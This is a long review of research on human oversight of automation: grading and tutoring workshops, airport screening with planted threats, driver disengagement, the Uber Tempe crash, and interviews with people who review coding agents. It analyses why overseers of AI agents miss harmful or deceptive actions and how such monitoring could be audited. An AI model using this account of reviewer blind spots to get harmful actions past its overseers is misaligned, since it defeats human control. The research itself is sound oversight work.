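The approach a grader chooses affects which errors they can find. Checking only full marks will reveal marks that are too high, while checking only failed tests will reveal marks that are too low. One participant who focused on full marks felt bad about taking points away from students. Another, who looked for students who had failed unfairly, had a better experience than the rest of their group. If overseers prefer to look for errors that are pleasant to correct, nobody will look for the others. Someone reviewing agents' work might similarly enjoy improving clumsy code but avoid questioning an urgent change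 that a colleague is waiting for.

In the second session, the groups designed their own interfaces on paper. Two of the four deliberately left out the option to accept or reject each test and included only a button to finish the whole task. An "accept" button beside every test makes each mark look like a decision for the grader, which encourages them to regrade everything. One of these two groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Another idea was to have the AI re-evaluate a test instead of letting the grader change the mark.

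In Baum and Laux's terms, removing the button replaces a gate with a switch, because each mark stands unless the grader objects. This works for grading because errors do no harm until the university releases the marks. It could also work for reviewing an agent's reversible edits in a batch, but not for an irreversible deletion that needs someone's permission first.

Removing the button also removes a weak record of which cases the overseer considered. A company could plant errors to check whether people still read the cases they leave unchanged. The workshops collected people's experiences and designs rather than counts of errors found, so they do not show whether graders catch more errors without the button.

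### Twelve considerations and how they conflict

The table lists the twelve considerations under the SMART characteristics they belong to, with examples from the grading task.

| SMART characteristic | Consideration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | A mix of exercises, answer lengths and types of mistake |
| Stimulating | Meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
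| Mastery | Understanding the AI | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Mastery | Understanding the overseer's role | A button to change a mark but none to accept it |
| Mastery | Feedback | Statistics that show how an intervention changed the marks |
| Autonomous | Control over timing | A place to save tests and return to them later |
| Autonomous | Control over method | Sorting and grouping, so that graders choose what to check |
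| Relational | Relationship with peers | A way to share interesting answers with other graders |
| Relational | Relationship with people affected | Encouraging comments for students |
| Relational | Relationship with the AI | A human-like AI with which to discuss decisions |
| Tolerable | Avoiding overload | Summary figures that help graders decide where to spend effort |
| Tolerable | Avoiding role conflict | Asking the AI to regrade a test instead of doing it |

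In the SMART model, stimulating work, autonomy and contact with others make work feel more meaningful, while mastery and tolerable demands reduce negative feelings such as stress. A grader who is anxious because nobody has explained their responsibilities may therefore get little relief from more interesting tests.

The considerations are prompts for designers, who will sometimes have to choose between them. For example, feedback can undermine an overseer's understanding of their role. If a screen shows how many tests a grader has not checked, the grader may feel overwhelmed or go back to checking everything. Reviewers could react the same way if their company told them every evening how many agent actions they had left unread.

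Closer contact with the people affected can make work more meaningful but also harder to stop. Some graders felt so responsible for students' marks that they would have finished the checking in their free time. It might be better for designers to show overseers the harm they have prevented than to remind them constantly of everyone who could be harmed.

Autonomy can also conflict with a clear role. One group valued control over timing but gave some of it up, postponing corrections to avoid slipping back into grading. These overseers chose the limit themselves, and it left them a meaningful job, whereas the drone overseers with one option had no say in their restriction.

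A friendly AI could make it harder for overseers to judge independently. One group designed a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared. The penguin would have made the work more fun, but it would also have revealed the AI's assessment before the grader read the answer. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features can encourage bias and over-reliance.

Using the AI's own certainty to choose cases carries a similar risk. One participant would have started with the least certain marks, "where they need me most". That saves time if the AI's certainty is well founded, but it leaves confident mistakes until last. An overseer could find some of them by spending part of the session on randomly chosen cases.

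Employers can meet some of overseers' needs without relying on the screen, such as by combining oversight with other work or arranging for feedback from a supervisor. Overseers who already have plenty of contact with colleagues may not need a sharing button.

### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

The same research group later tried several of these ideas in a real job. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months while 159 students used an AI learning assistant for their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, identify undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and write feedback on what it should have done.

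The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it changed the assistant, so the researchers used it only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's instructions. During the term, a researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the tutors attended workshops after 6 and 12 weeks and filled in four questionnaires.

The tutors were mostly satisfied with their autonomy and workload. They disliked reading similar conversations, not knowing whether their feedback had any effect, and having little connection with students. One said that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Autonomy was a clear problem in the drone experiment but hardly came up here, presumably because the tutors could largely decide when and how to do their five reviews. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each request has a level of autonomy closer to that of the drone overseers.

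In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes together.

| Change | What it allowed or did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors selected conversations by length and other criteria | Gave tutors more control and helped them find interesting cases |
| Peer sharing | Tutors posted conversations with comments for other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
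| Save for later | Tutors set conversations aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Tutors wrote to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | Allowed targeted corrections but created little connection |
| Change in the AI's behaviour | Tutors' feedback led to shorter explanations and less revealing hints | Clarified the purpose of the work, but happened only once |

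The tutors most valued **choosing their cases** and **contact with their peers**. Seven of the eight welcomed the control the filter gave them. Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, and peer sharing gave them an official place to do it. Messaging students added less to their sense of connection, probably because the students were anonymous and could not reply.

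Letting overseers choose what to review could also leave gaps. If every tutor filters for long, unusual conversations, nobody will notice a mistake that the assistant repeats in short, dull ones. The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the filter may have made the work more interesting without improving the oversight.

Questionnaire ratings of the tutors' **sense of mastery** also rose between the two workshops for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. The questions covered whether tutors got information about their performance, got feedback from colleagues, and had clear goals. Tutors who had just received a feedback inbox would naturally give higher ratings on some of these, which does not mean they had become better at recognising a bad answer.

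Repetition remained a problem. Six tutors raised it in the first workshop and all eight in the second, even though they valued the filter. They suggested grouping similar conversations and commenting on each group at once, or giving a quick thumbs up or down and writing only when they had something to add. Grouping would reduce the repetition, but the tutors would depend on the software that grouped and summarised the conversations. If one harmful agent action ended up in a group of 40 routine ones, a reviewer might approve the whole group.

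**The tutors also continued to doubt whether their work mattered.** Seven expressed this doubt in the first workshop and all eight in the second. They had seen the assistant's behaviour change once, but could not tell whether any particular comment had contributed. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot solve this when the organisation has not connected overseers' interventions to the system's behaviour. An agent reviewer who refuses a request usually sees an immediate effect, so the tutors' experience is more relevant to someone who reviews finished runs and sends comments to the team that maintains the agent.

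The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for a good answer. One realised they had treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. An interface could show tutors where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide how much help the assistant should give a student. Without that decision, nobody can tell how many errors a tutor missed. Reviewers of AI agents would have the same problem whenever a company asks them to stop "inappropriate" actions without saying what those are.

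Several tutors found the work rewarding because they learned from it, for example about how the assistant answers. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from the AI what a good answer looks like may become less able to judge it independently. Employers could get much of the motivational benefit by having overseers learn from colleagues or independently checked examples instead.

### What eight tutors can show

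A study this small can reveal problems a designer would not have predicted and how people explain them. The tutors did the work as part of their ordinary job, and for much longer than any participant in the drone experiment or the grading workshops. All eight still doubted their impact after the changes, which is good evidence that the new interface had not solved the problem for them. The study does not measure how common the problem is among overseers elsewhere.

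The study is much weaker evidence about what caused the improvements. All the tutors received all six changes at once, and nobody kept using the old interface for comparison. They had the new version for only about three weeks, so they might have responded to its novelty. Some had also reported falling mastery earlier in the term, and their ratings might have recovered anyway.

The rise in mastery was probably not due to chance alone. If each rating that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, seven rises and no falls would occur about once in 128 times. The evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because the researchers looked at five characteristics and this was the clearest improvement. The calculation also doesn't show which of the six changes caused the rise, or whether any of them did.

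The questionnaires and workshops also gave conflicting results about contact with other people. In the second workshop, tutors described a new sense of community, but all except one rated the task as no more relational than before, and some rated it lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made tutors more aware of what was still missing. The questionnaire's wording may also explain the ratings, because one of the two questions about relationships asked whether the work significantly affected other people's lives. A tutor could feel closer to colleagues and still give a low rating if they doubted that their feedback helped students.

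Ratings of how tolerable the work was also fell somewhat over time. The end of term is a plausible cause, because the tutors were students and had more of their own work to do then. A comparison group would have helped. The researchers could have given half the tutors the new interface in week 9 and the other half a few weeks later. With four people in each half, though, only a very large difference would have been convincing.

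### Measuring the errors people catch

In *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) directly measured how well people detected errors in information that an AI had extracted. They ran two online experiments and used signal detection theory to analyse participants' performance. The first experiment varied what participants learned before they began checking, and the second varied how they saw the information during the task. Both changes significantly affected error detection.

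These experiments changed what overseers knew and saw (their "epistemic access", in Sterz and colleagues' terms), rather than how much variety, autonomy or responsibility they had. They support trying new briefings and screen layouts, which are much easier to change than a whole job. A company might begin each review session with examples of recent agent failures, or display the agent's original goal beside every request. It would still need to test these ideas, because a statistically significant effect can be small, and checking an extracted fact is simpler than judging what a command will do.

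A new version of the drone experiment could measure the quality of the work and the errors caught. The AI would occasionally grey out the only action that could save the drone, and every participant would be able to override it. Some people would get one recommended action and others two or four. The experimenters could then see whether people with a single recommendation found the work less meaningful, corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, or overrode it more often when it was right. They would need to make those mistakes rare and the sessions much longer than ten minutes to learn much about a reviewer who sees two harmful requests a day.

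## Field studies and accident reports from long-running supervision

Airport baggage screening combines rare targets with long working days, and researchers can count the targets people miss, which they can't do in most workplaces. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide within seconds whether to let each bag through or send it for a search by hand. Real bombs and guns hardly ever appear, so airports add fake ones.

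### False threats in real bags

Airports call this technique threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the image of a randomly chosen bag. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study in which screeners had 20 seconds to judge each image and had to mark any prohibited item and identify its type. The system immediately pointed out false threats. Staff then screened those bags again, presumably because a false threat could distract someone from a real one.

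The false threats counteract the prevalence effect by making targets less rare, and they let the airport calculate each screener's hit rate. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger add that screeners would otherwise get very little feedback, and that regular feedback may improve their motivation and detection.

In Buser and colleagues' data, roughly one image in 45 contained a false threat. At that rate, the hypothetical reviewer would see about nine planted requests a day in addition to the two harmful ones. This could greatly increase the share of harmful requests caught by a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. With a sensitivity of 2 and only two harmful requests a day, such a reviewer catches about 5% of them. Adding the planted requests makes 11 targets among the 398 harmless requests, which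 lowers the best likelihood-ratio threshold for stopping a request from 199 to about 36. The reviewer would then catch about 21% of harmful requests and stop about one harmless request a day.

The calculation assumes that planted requests are as hard to recognise as real ones, and that the reviewer cares just as much about missing them. The first assumption does not fully hold at airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of false threat images. The screeners found visible flaws in 24% of the images, unrealistic situations in 26%, and at least one of the two in 34%. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws could have a high hit rate for false threats and still miss a real knife. A reviewer could learn to recognise an agent's planted requests in the same way, for example if they name a folder that no real project uses.

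Measuring reliably with planted errors also takes time. If a reviewer catches about 85% of them, the company needs around 200 to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, which would take 22 working days at nine a day. The company would also have to ensure that approving a planted request does no damage. Planting an error in a long run would be harder still, because every earlier step would have to be consistent with it.

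### The 20-minute limit

European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a 10-minute break or move to another task. Buser and colleagues found no basis for this limit in research on X-ray screening. They cite an airport security expert who traced it to vigilance experiments, in which detection often fell after about 15 minutes.

An 18-week field study at an international airport tested the limit on session length. The study randomly assigned screeners either to continue as before or to work for up to 60 minutes at a time, with permission to stop earlier if they felt tired. The analysis covered more than 436,000 images and the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Sessions averaged about 35 minutes in the first group allowed to work longer and 21 minutes in the control group.

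The two groups had almost the same average hit rate for false threats, 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with the usual ones. They also sent similar shares of bags for a manual search. However, hit rates varied so much between individuals that the comparison could have missed a real drop of about 4 percentage points.

Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell significantly over time only when the number of images per minute was high, and only about 15% of images arrived at those times. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), which Buser and colleagues describe, found a similar pattern. The hit rate was stable at a slow pace, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

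These results differ from the laboratory findings. Mackworth's watchers got worse within half an hour even though they had little to do, whereas screeners on quiet shifts showed no measurable decline. If boredom were the main cause, the decline should have appeared on the quiet shifts. Screeners missed more on busy shifts, which exhaustion would explain, but they also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a search, whereas people in vigilance experiments usually slow down as they tire.

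Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's (2020) theory that people protect their mental resources by deciding more quickly and reporting fewer targets, without necessarily becoming less able to recognise one. The study could not confirm the last point, because it recorded how many bags screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless. It therefore could not separate screeners' ability to recognise a target (sensitivity) from their readiness to report one (the criterion).

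The way airports measure detection may also explain some of the disagreement, because screeners regularly see targets and learn whether they found them, and both reduced misses in the laboratory. The stable hit rate is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer who never sees a planted error could safely work for an hour. The screeners in this study also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and could stop when they felt tired, so the longest sessions probably happened on days when they felt able to continue.

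The time limit may matter less than who is screening and how busy they are. Differences between screeners accounted for about 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload and the other measured conditions combined. A company that plants errors could use the results to decide which reviewers need more training or shorter sessions, instead of giving everyone the same limit.

Reviewers' workload should also be measured by the share of their time it takes up. The screeners handled seven bags a minute but needed only about 3.6 seconds for each, so they were busy about 42% of the time. A reviewer who gets one request every 72 seconds and needs a full minute to understand it would be busy about 83% of the time.

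Screeners tended to favour a limit somewhat above 20 minutes. Fifteen of those with longer sessions answered a final survey, and on average they considered about 32 minutes ideal and found it hard to continue after about 39. The longer-session group also reported more engagement than the control group, and no more distress. Buser and colleagues suggest that the freedom to decide when to stop may have contributed to this, as work design theory would predict, although the screeners' knowledge that they were helping with research might have had the same effect.

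### Drivers over four weeks

Drivers who use partial automation have a similar job, but nobody plants hazards to test them. The car steers and controls its speed, while they have to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied how the behaviour of ten volunteer drivers changed as they got used to Pilot Assist, a Volvo S90 feature that kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel.

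*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a trial the institute ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a month, the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they were at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures. The institute originally reported a smaller rise in disengagement, then found errors in how its staff had coded the video.

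A very rare event may still be rare after a 17-fold increase. Drivers with both hands in their lap may also still be watching the road carefully, and the trial did not test whether drivers missed hazards. But the change seems to have come from the automation, not simply from getting used to the car. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, note that in the later part of the earlier trial the same people were more likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

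In the institute's original analysis, people were at first about as attentive with the automation as without it. This supports Spatola's advice to test people after repeated exposure to a system.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders that become more insistent if the driver does not respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that some drivers did other things while still meeting these systems' requirements. CLM (2024) describes a second study, in which people using Tesla's Autopilot learned when a reminder would come and responded in time to prevent stronger warnings. Drivers responded to the reminders, but their responses were not good evidence that they were watching the road. IIHS president David Harkey commented that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly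 that.

The same thing could happen if a company made its reviewers tick a box marked "I have read this request" or disabled the "approve" button for ten seconds, because reviewers could tick the box or wait without reading anything. Planted errors are harder to get around, provided reviewers cannot tell that they are planted, because reviewers have to find them. IIHS has since started to rate carmakers' safeguards (*Partial Driving Automation Safeguards*, 2024), which at least gives manufacturers a reason to improve them.

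### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to oversee it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

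The operator had to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Since her training, she had supervised the car on the same 11-mile loop 73 times. Uber's test cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times.

During the trip, a television show was streaming on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The table shows the last few seconds before the crash.

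| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The system first detected the pedestrian but did not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have been expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop the car before it reached her |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, and held back its response for one second |
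| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, because she would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Uber had designed the system to wait before emergency braking so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops and the operator could intervene if the danger was real. The operator was supposed to make up for the system's mistakes, but one who waited for its alarm would have responded too late to do so.

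The mistake was also foreseeable. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators had met people doing so and Uber trained them for it. Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, switching between vehicle, bicycle and other, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid interference between its radar and Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

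### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The driver watched the road, and a colleague in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both tasks to one person so it could run more cars.

Removing the second operator affected more than the workload. The NTSB observed that the second person could have spotted a danger and reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, but someone who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report them. The student pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals, so a second person might not have noticed the pedestrian, but they would surely have noticed a television show playing in the next seat.

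Uber could also check on operators through a camera facing them in each car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's rule against using phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the crash. In late 2017, she had received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Like many of the managers' ratings in research on work design, these criteria did not measure whether she noticed dangers.

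Shorter shifts would not have prevented the crash. Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving without a break, compared with 20 minutes of screening at European airports. However, the operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and the streaming had begun before she reached them, so this was not the gradual decline that Mackworth measured. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and it also called one 26.5-second look downwards deliberate. More interesting work might help someone whose attention drifts, but a company also has to check for people who have stopped doing the job.

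The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes at Uber, including inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of protection against complacency, and attributed these to a poor safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department and had given a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

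Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash with two people in each car. When the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also let both automatic systems brake in emergencies, limited the cars to 25 miles per hour, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. The NTSB welcomed these changes, but Uber made them all at about the same time, so no one could tell from its later safety record which ones worked.

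### What investigators can learn from failures

An accident report can provide strong evidence about one chain of events. The Tempe investigators had recordings of the operator's gaze, the car's sensor data and tests of its brakes, so they could work out what would probably have happened if she had been watching. They could not tell how much her behaviour, or the switch to one operator, had increased the risk of a crash, because that would require information about trips that ended safely.

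Uber did not have this information either, because it recorded a check only when the check revealed a rule violation. Nobody could tell whether the 18 operators came from 20 checks or 2,000. The institute's account of partial automation has the same gap. Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had identified disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash investigation he had seen, but drivers are also disengaged on many trips that end safely.

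Suppose a company investigates 20 harmful agent actions that got past its reviewers, and finds that reviewers had approved 18 of them within ten seconds. If 90% of all approvals are that fast, a fast approval is no more likely than a slower one to let through a harmful action. If only 30% are that fast, it is about 21 times as likely. The 20 investigations would look the same in both cases, so the company would also need a random sample of ordinary approvals, including how long each one took.

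Even a ratio of 21 would not prove that speed causes failures. Reviewers might approve requests quickly because they look harmless, and the most deceptive harmful requests would look harmless too. The company could learn more by randomly assigning some reviewers a smaller queue and comparing how many planted errors each group catches. The airport study randomly assigned session length but not how busy screeners were, so passengers' luggage or other conditions at busy times might explain part of the effect of busyness, even though the study adjusted for time of day.

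Studying only failures can also hide what people do well. Operators in Tempe told investigators that they regularly came across pedestrians crossing in unexpected places. Nearly all of those encounters must have ended safely, but a report on one crash contains little about how operators handled them.

### Doctors working without their AI

Someone who works with AI for months might also become worse at doing the job without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can point out suspicious areas on the screen as they work.

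Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports on a study at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those done before the centres introduced AI.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could have been fairly small or much larger. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

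The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, or the doctors may have had less time for each examination. A comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months would have helped to rule these explanations out, but the study had none. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. Budzyń and colleagues also stressed the limits of an observational study, according to a Scimex media release.

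By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's data as a sign that doctors learn from working with AI over the long term. Both learning and deskilling are plausible, since a doctor who studies each area the AI marks may learn what to look for, while one who waits for the marks may stop searching carefully.

Even if the fall in the Polish study was real, lost skill may not have caused it. The doctors were experienced, and a few months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly because they had come to expect an alert. In a reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research on automation bias, which could be relevant. If reduced effort was the cause, reminding doctors that the AI was off might help at once, whereas regaining lost skill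 would take practice.

Occasional practice may not be enough. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual work, and in one laboratory experiment, ten minutes of manual work helped people detect failures. The Polish centres kept performing examinations without AI throughout, but the detection rate in those examinations fell. The study does not show how much unaided work would have been enough.

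A company could test for the same problem when it introduces a filter that flags suspicious agent requests. It could give the filter to half of its reviewers in the first month and to the rest six months later. During those six months, all of them would spend one day a month reviewing requests without the filter, with planted errors in the queue. If only the reviewers who normally had the filter began to miss more of these errors, a change in the agents or the season could not easily explain the difference.

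## Interviews and fieldwork with people who oversee AI agents

To learn why someone stopped looking, researchers have to talk to people or watch them work, because a count of missed targets doesn't explain it. Three publications from 2026 do this with people who use AI agents.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eight students and four working professionals about times when they had accepted AI output without much checking, followed by an experiment in which 36 people programmed with a coding agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who test how well agents such as Claude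 Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks.

Most of these people had given the agent its task themselves and could decide how closely to check its work, unlike the hypothetical reviewer with a queue of 400 requests. The table shows what the agents did and what remained for a person to do.

| Setting | The agent's task | What people could see | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Anything from a single answer to a complete program | Mostly the finished result, with some approval prompts and summaries | Decide whether it was good enough |
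| Programming experiment | One short Python function | The code, the agent's replies, and whether basic checks passed | Find out whether the code met every requirement |
| Professional development | Usually a small change taking a minute or less, but 15 to 25 minutes for some prototypes and heavy users | The plan, the agent's stated reasoning, a log of actions and the changed code | Set limits, agree on a plan and review the result |
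| Biology laboratory | A data analysis with several dependent steps | Output files, logs and plots, examined after the run | Judge whether the method was valid |

### Why people check less

The 12 people in the first set of interviews did not think everything deserved a close look. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or uninterested in the task, and when they were confident in the AI. One examined the AI's work at first, saw that it was good and decided to leave the rest to the AI. This resembles the complacency in the 1992 gauge experiment, except that this person said they chose to check less.

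Agents make it easier for users to stop following the work. One student remembered copying code back and forth with earlier AI tools, whereas a coding agent keeps trying until it has something to show. Users have little to do while they wait, and one scrolled through YouTube. Another tried a few functions of the finished program and moved on without reading the code. A third rarely looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

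People who investigate only crashes can miss other mistakes, such as when a program runs but produces slightly wrong totals. They will therefore tend to think the agent makes fewer mistakes than it does.

Interviewees did not always know when they had stopped checking. One knew and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not notice when they were busy. A third realised only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees can't report lapses they never discovered, so interviews probably make reduced checking look more deliberate than it is.

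Dissanayake and colleagues also asked how an observer might recognize careless oversight. People mentioned short prompts, skimming, few follow-up questions and approving commands unread, but none of these was a reliable sign. For example, a short prompt may be precise, and a long exchange may consist only of "this did not work, fix this".

### Work before and during the run

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some kept a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Many also worked out a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and divided the job into pieces small enough to test. One developer wrote the central part of the code himself when the agent repeatedly misunderstood the task while planning.

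This part of the job has the variety that work design theory recommends and draws on the developers' expertise. It also takes effort, and developers could not always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed or when explaining a task would take longer than doing it.

Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent while it ran. The researchers suggest that this was because the tasks were short enough that people could wait for the result. Those who did notice trouble relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often didn't work, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting wastes little time when a run lasts a minute but much more when it lasts several hours, so these habits may not suit the longer runs now possible.

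The developers talked most about reviewing the result. Someone else's code is harder to follow than one's own, and one developer spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Corrections add to the work because an agent asked to fix one fault may alter other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. Planning may be varied, but reviewing can be as repetitive as the tutors found their reviews of a learning assistant.

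The developers had a good deal of freedom in how they oversaw agents, and their responsibilities influenced how they used it. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that depended on his knowing exactly what it did, and he expected questions that he could not answer without reading the code. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that she needed only for a demonstration.

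### Shortcuts in reviewing

Few developers read everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that they used when reviewing an agent's work:

- **Trusting the plan.** Developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. One looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between.
- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed its tests, developers took it to be correct. One thought that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests.
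- **Skimming.** They glanced over summaries, function names or diagrams. Some of these came from the agent itself, so a mistaken summary could hide a mistake in the code.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

As the last example shows, a person can read something without checking it. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their outputs agreed. This is a reasonable precaution, but two agents may make the same mistake, just as two people looking at one display may.

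Each shortcut saves time and will often give the right answer. The interviews cannot show how often it gives the wrong one, because nobody compared the developers' judgements with the quality of the code.

### When the tests pass and the code is wrong

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues makes that comparison for the second shortcut. Each participant used an agent for six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the basic checks fail in two others, and had a hidden fault that the checks did not detect in the last two. One program with a hidden fault was supposed to subtract refunds from customers' bills but did not. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

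Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| Step reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
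| Fixed the fault, by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

People did some extra checking in nearly every case, so telling them to check more would probably have achieved little. They most often missed the fault because their checks were too general. Someone who reran the example supplied with the billing task, or asked the agent to "check the code", could easily miss it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it.

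After 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, because people who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. A company could ask reviewers to rate their thoroughness after each session, but should compare each person's ratings only with their own earlier ones.

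Successful cases took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and people spent more of that time without typing. They may have been reading and thinking during the pauses. Time is an uncertain measure of care, though, because anyone who found a fault then had to spend time repairing it.

After the first round, participants saw which of their three solutions had worked. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said he had thought all three were right and looked harder after learning that one had failed. This supports giving reviewers feedback from audits, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Participants may also have become readier to suspect faults without becoming better at judging code.

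Obvious faults may have had a brief effect too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Bursts of frequent targets helped people in visual search, and this result suggests that a single correct task could undo some of the benefit. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants fixed about the same share of hidden faults before and after seeing an obvious one.

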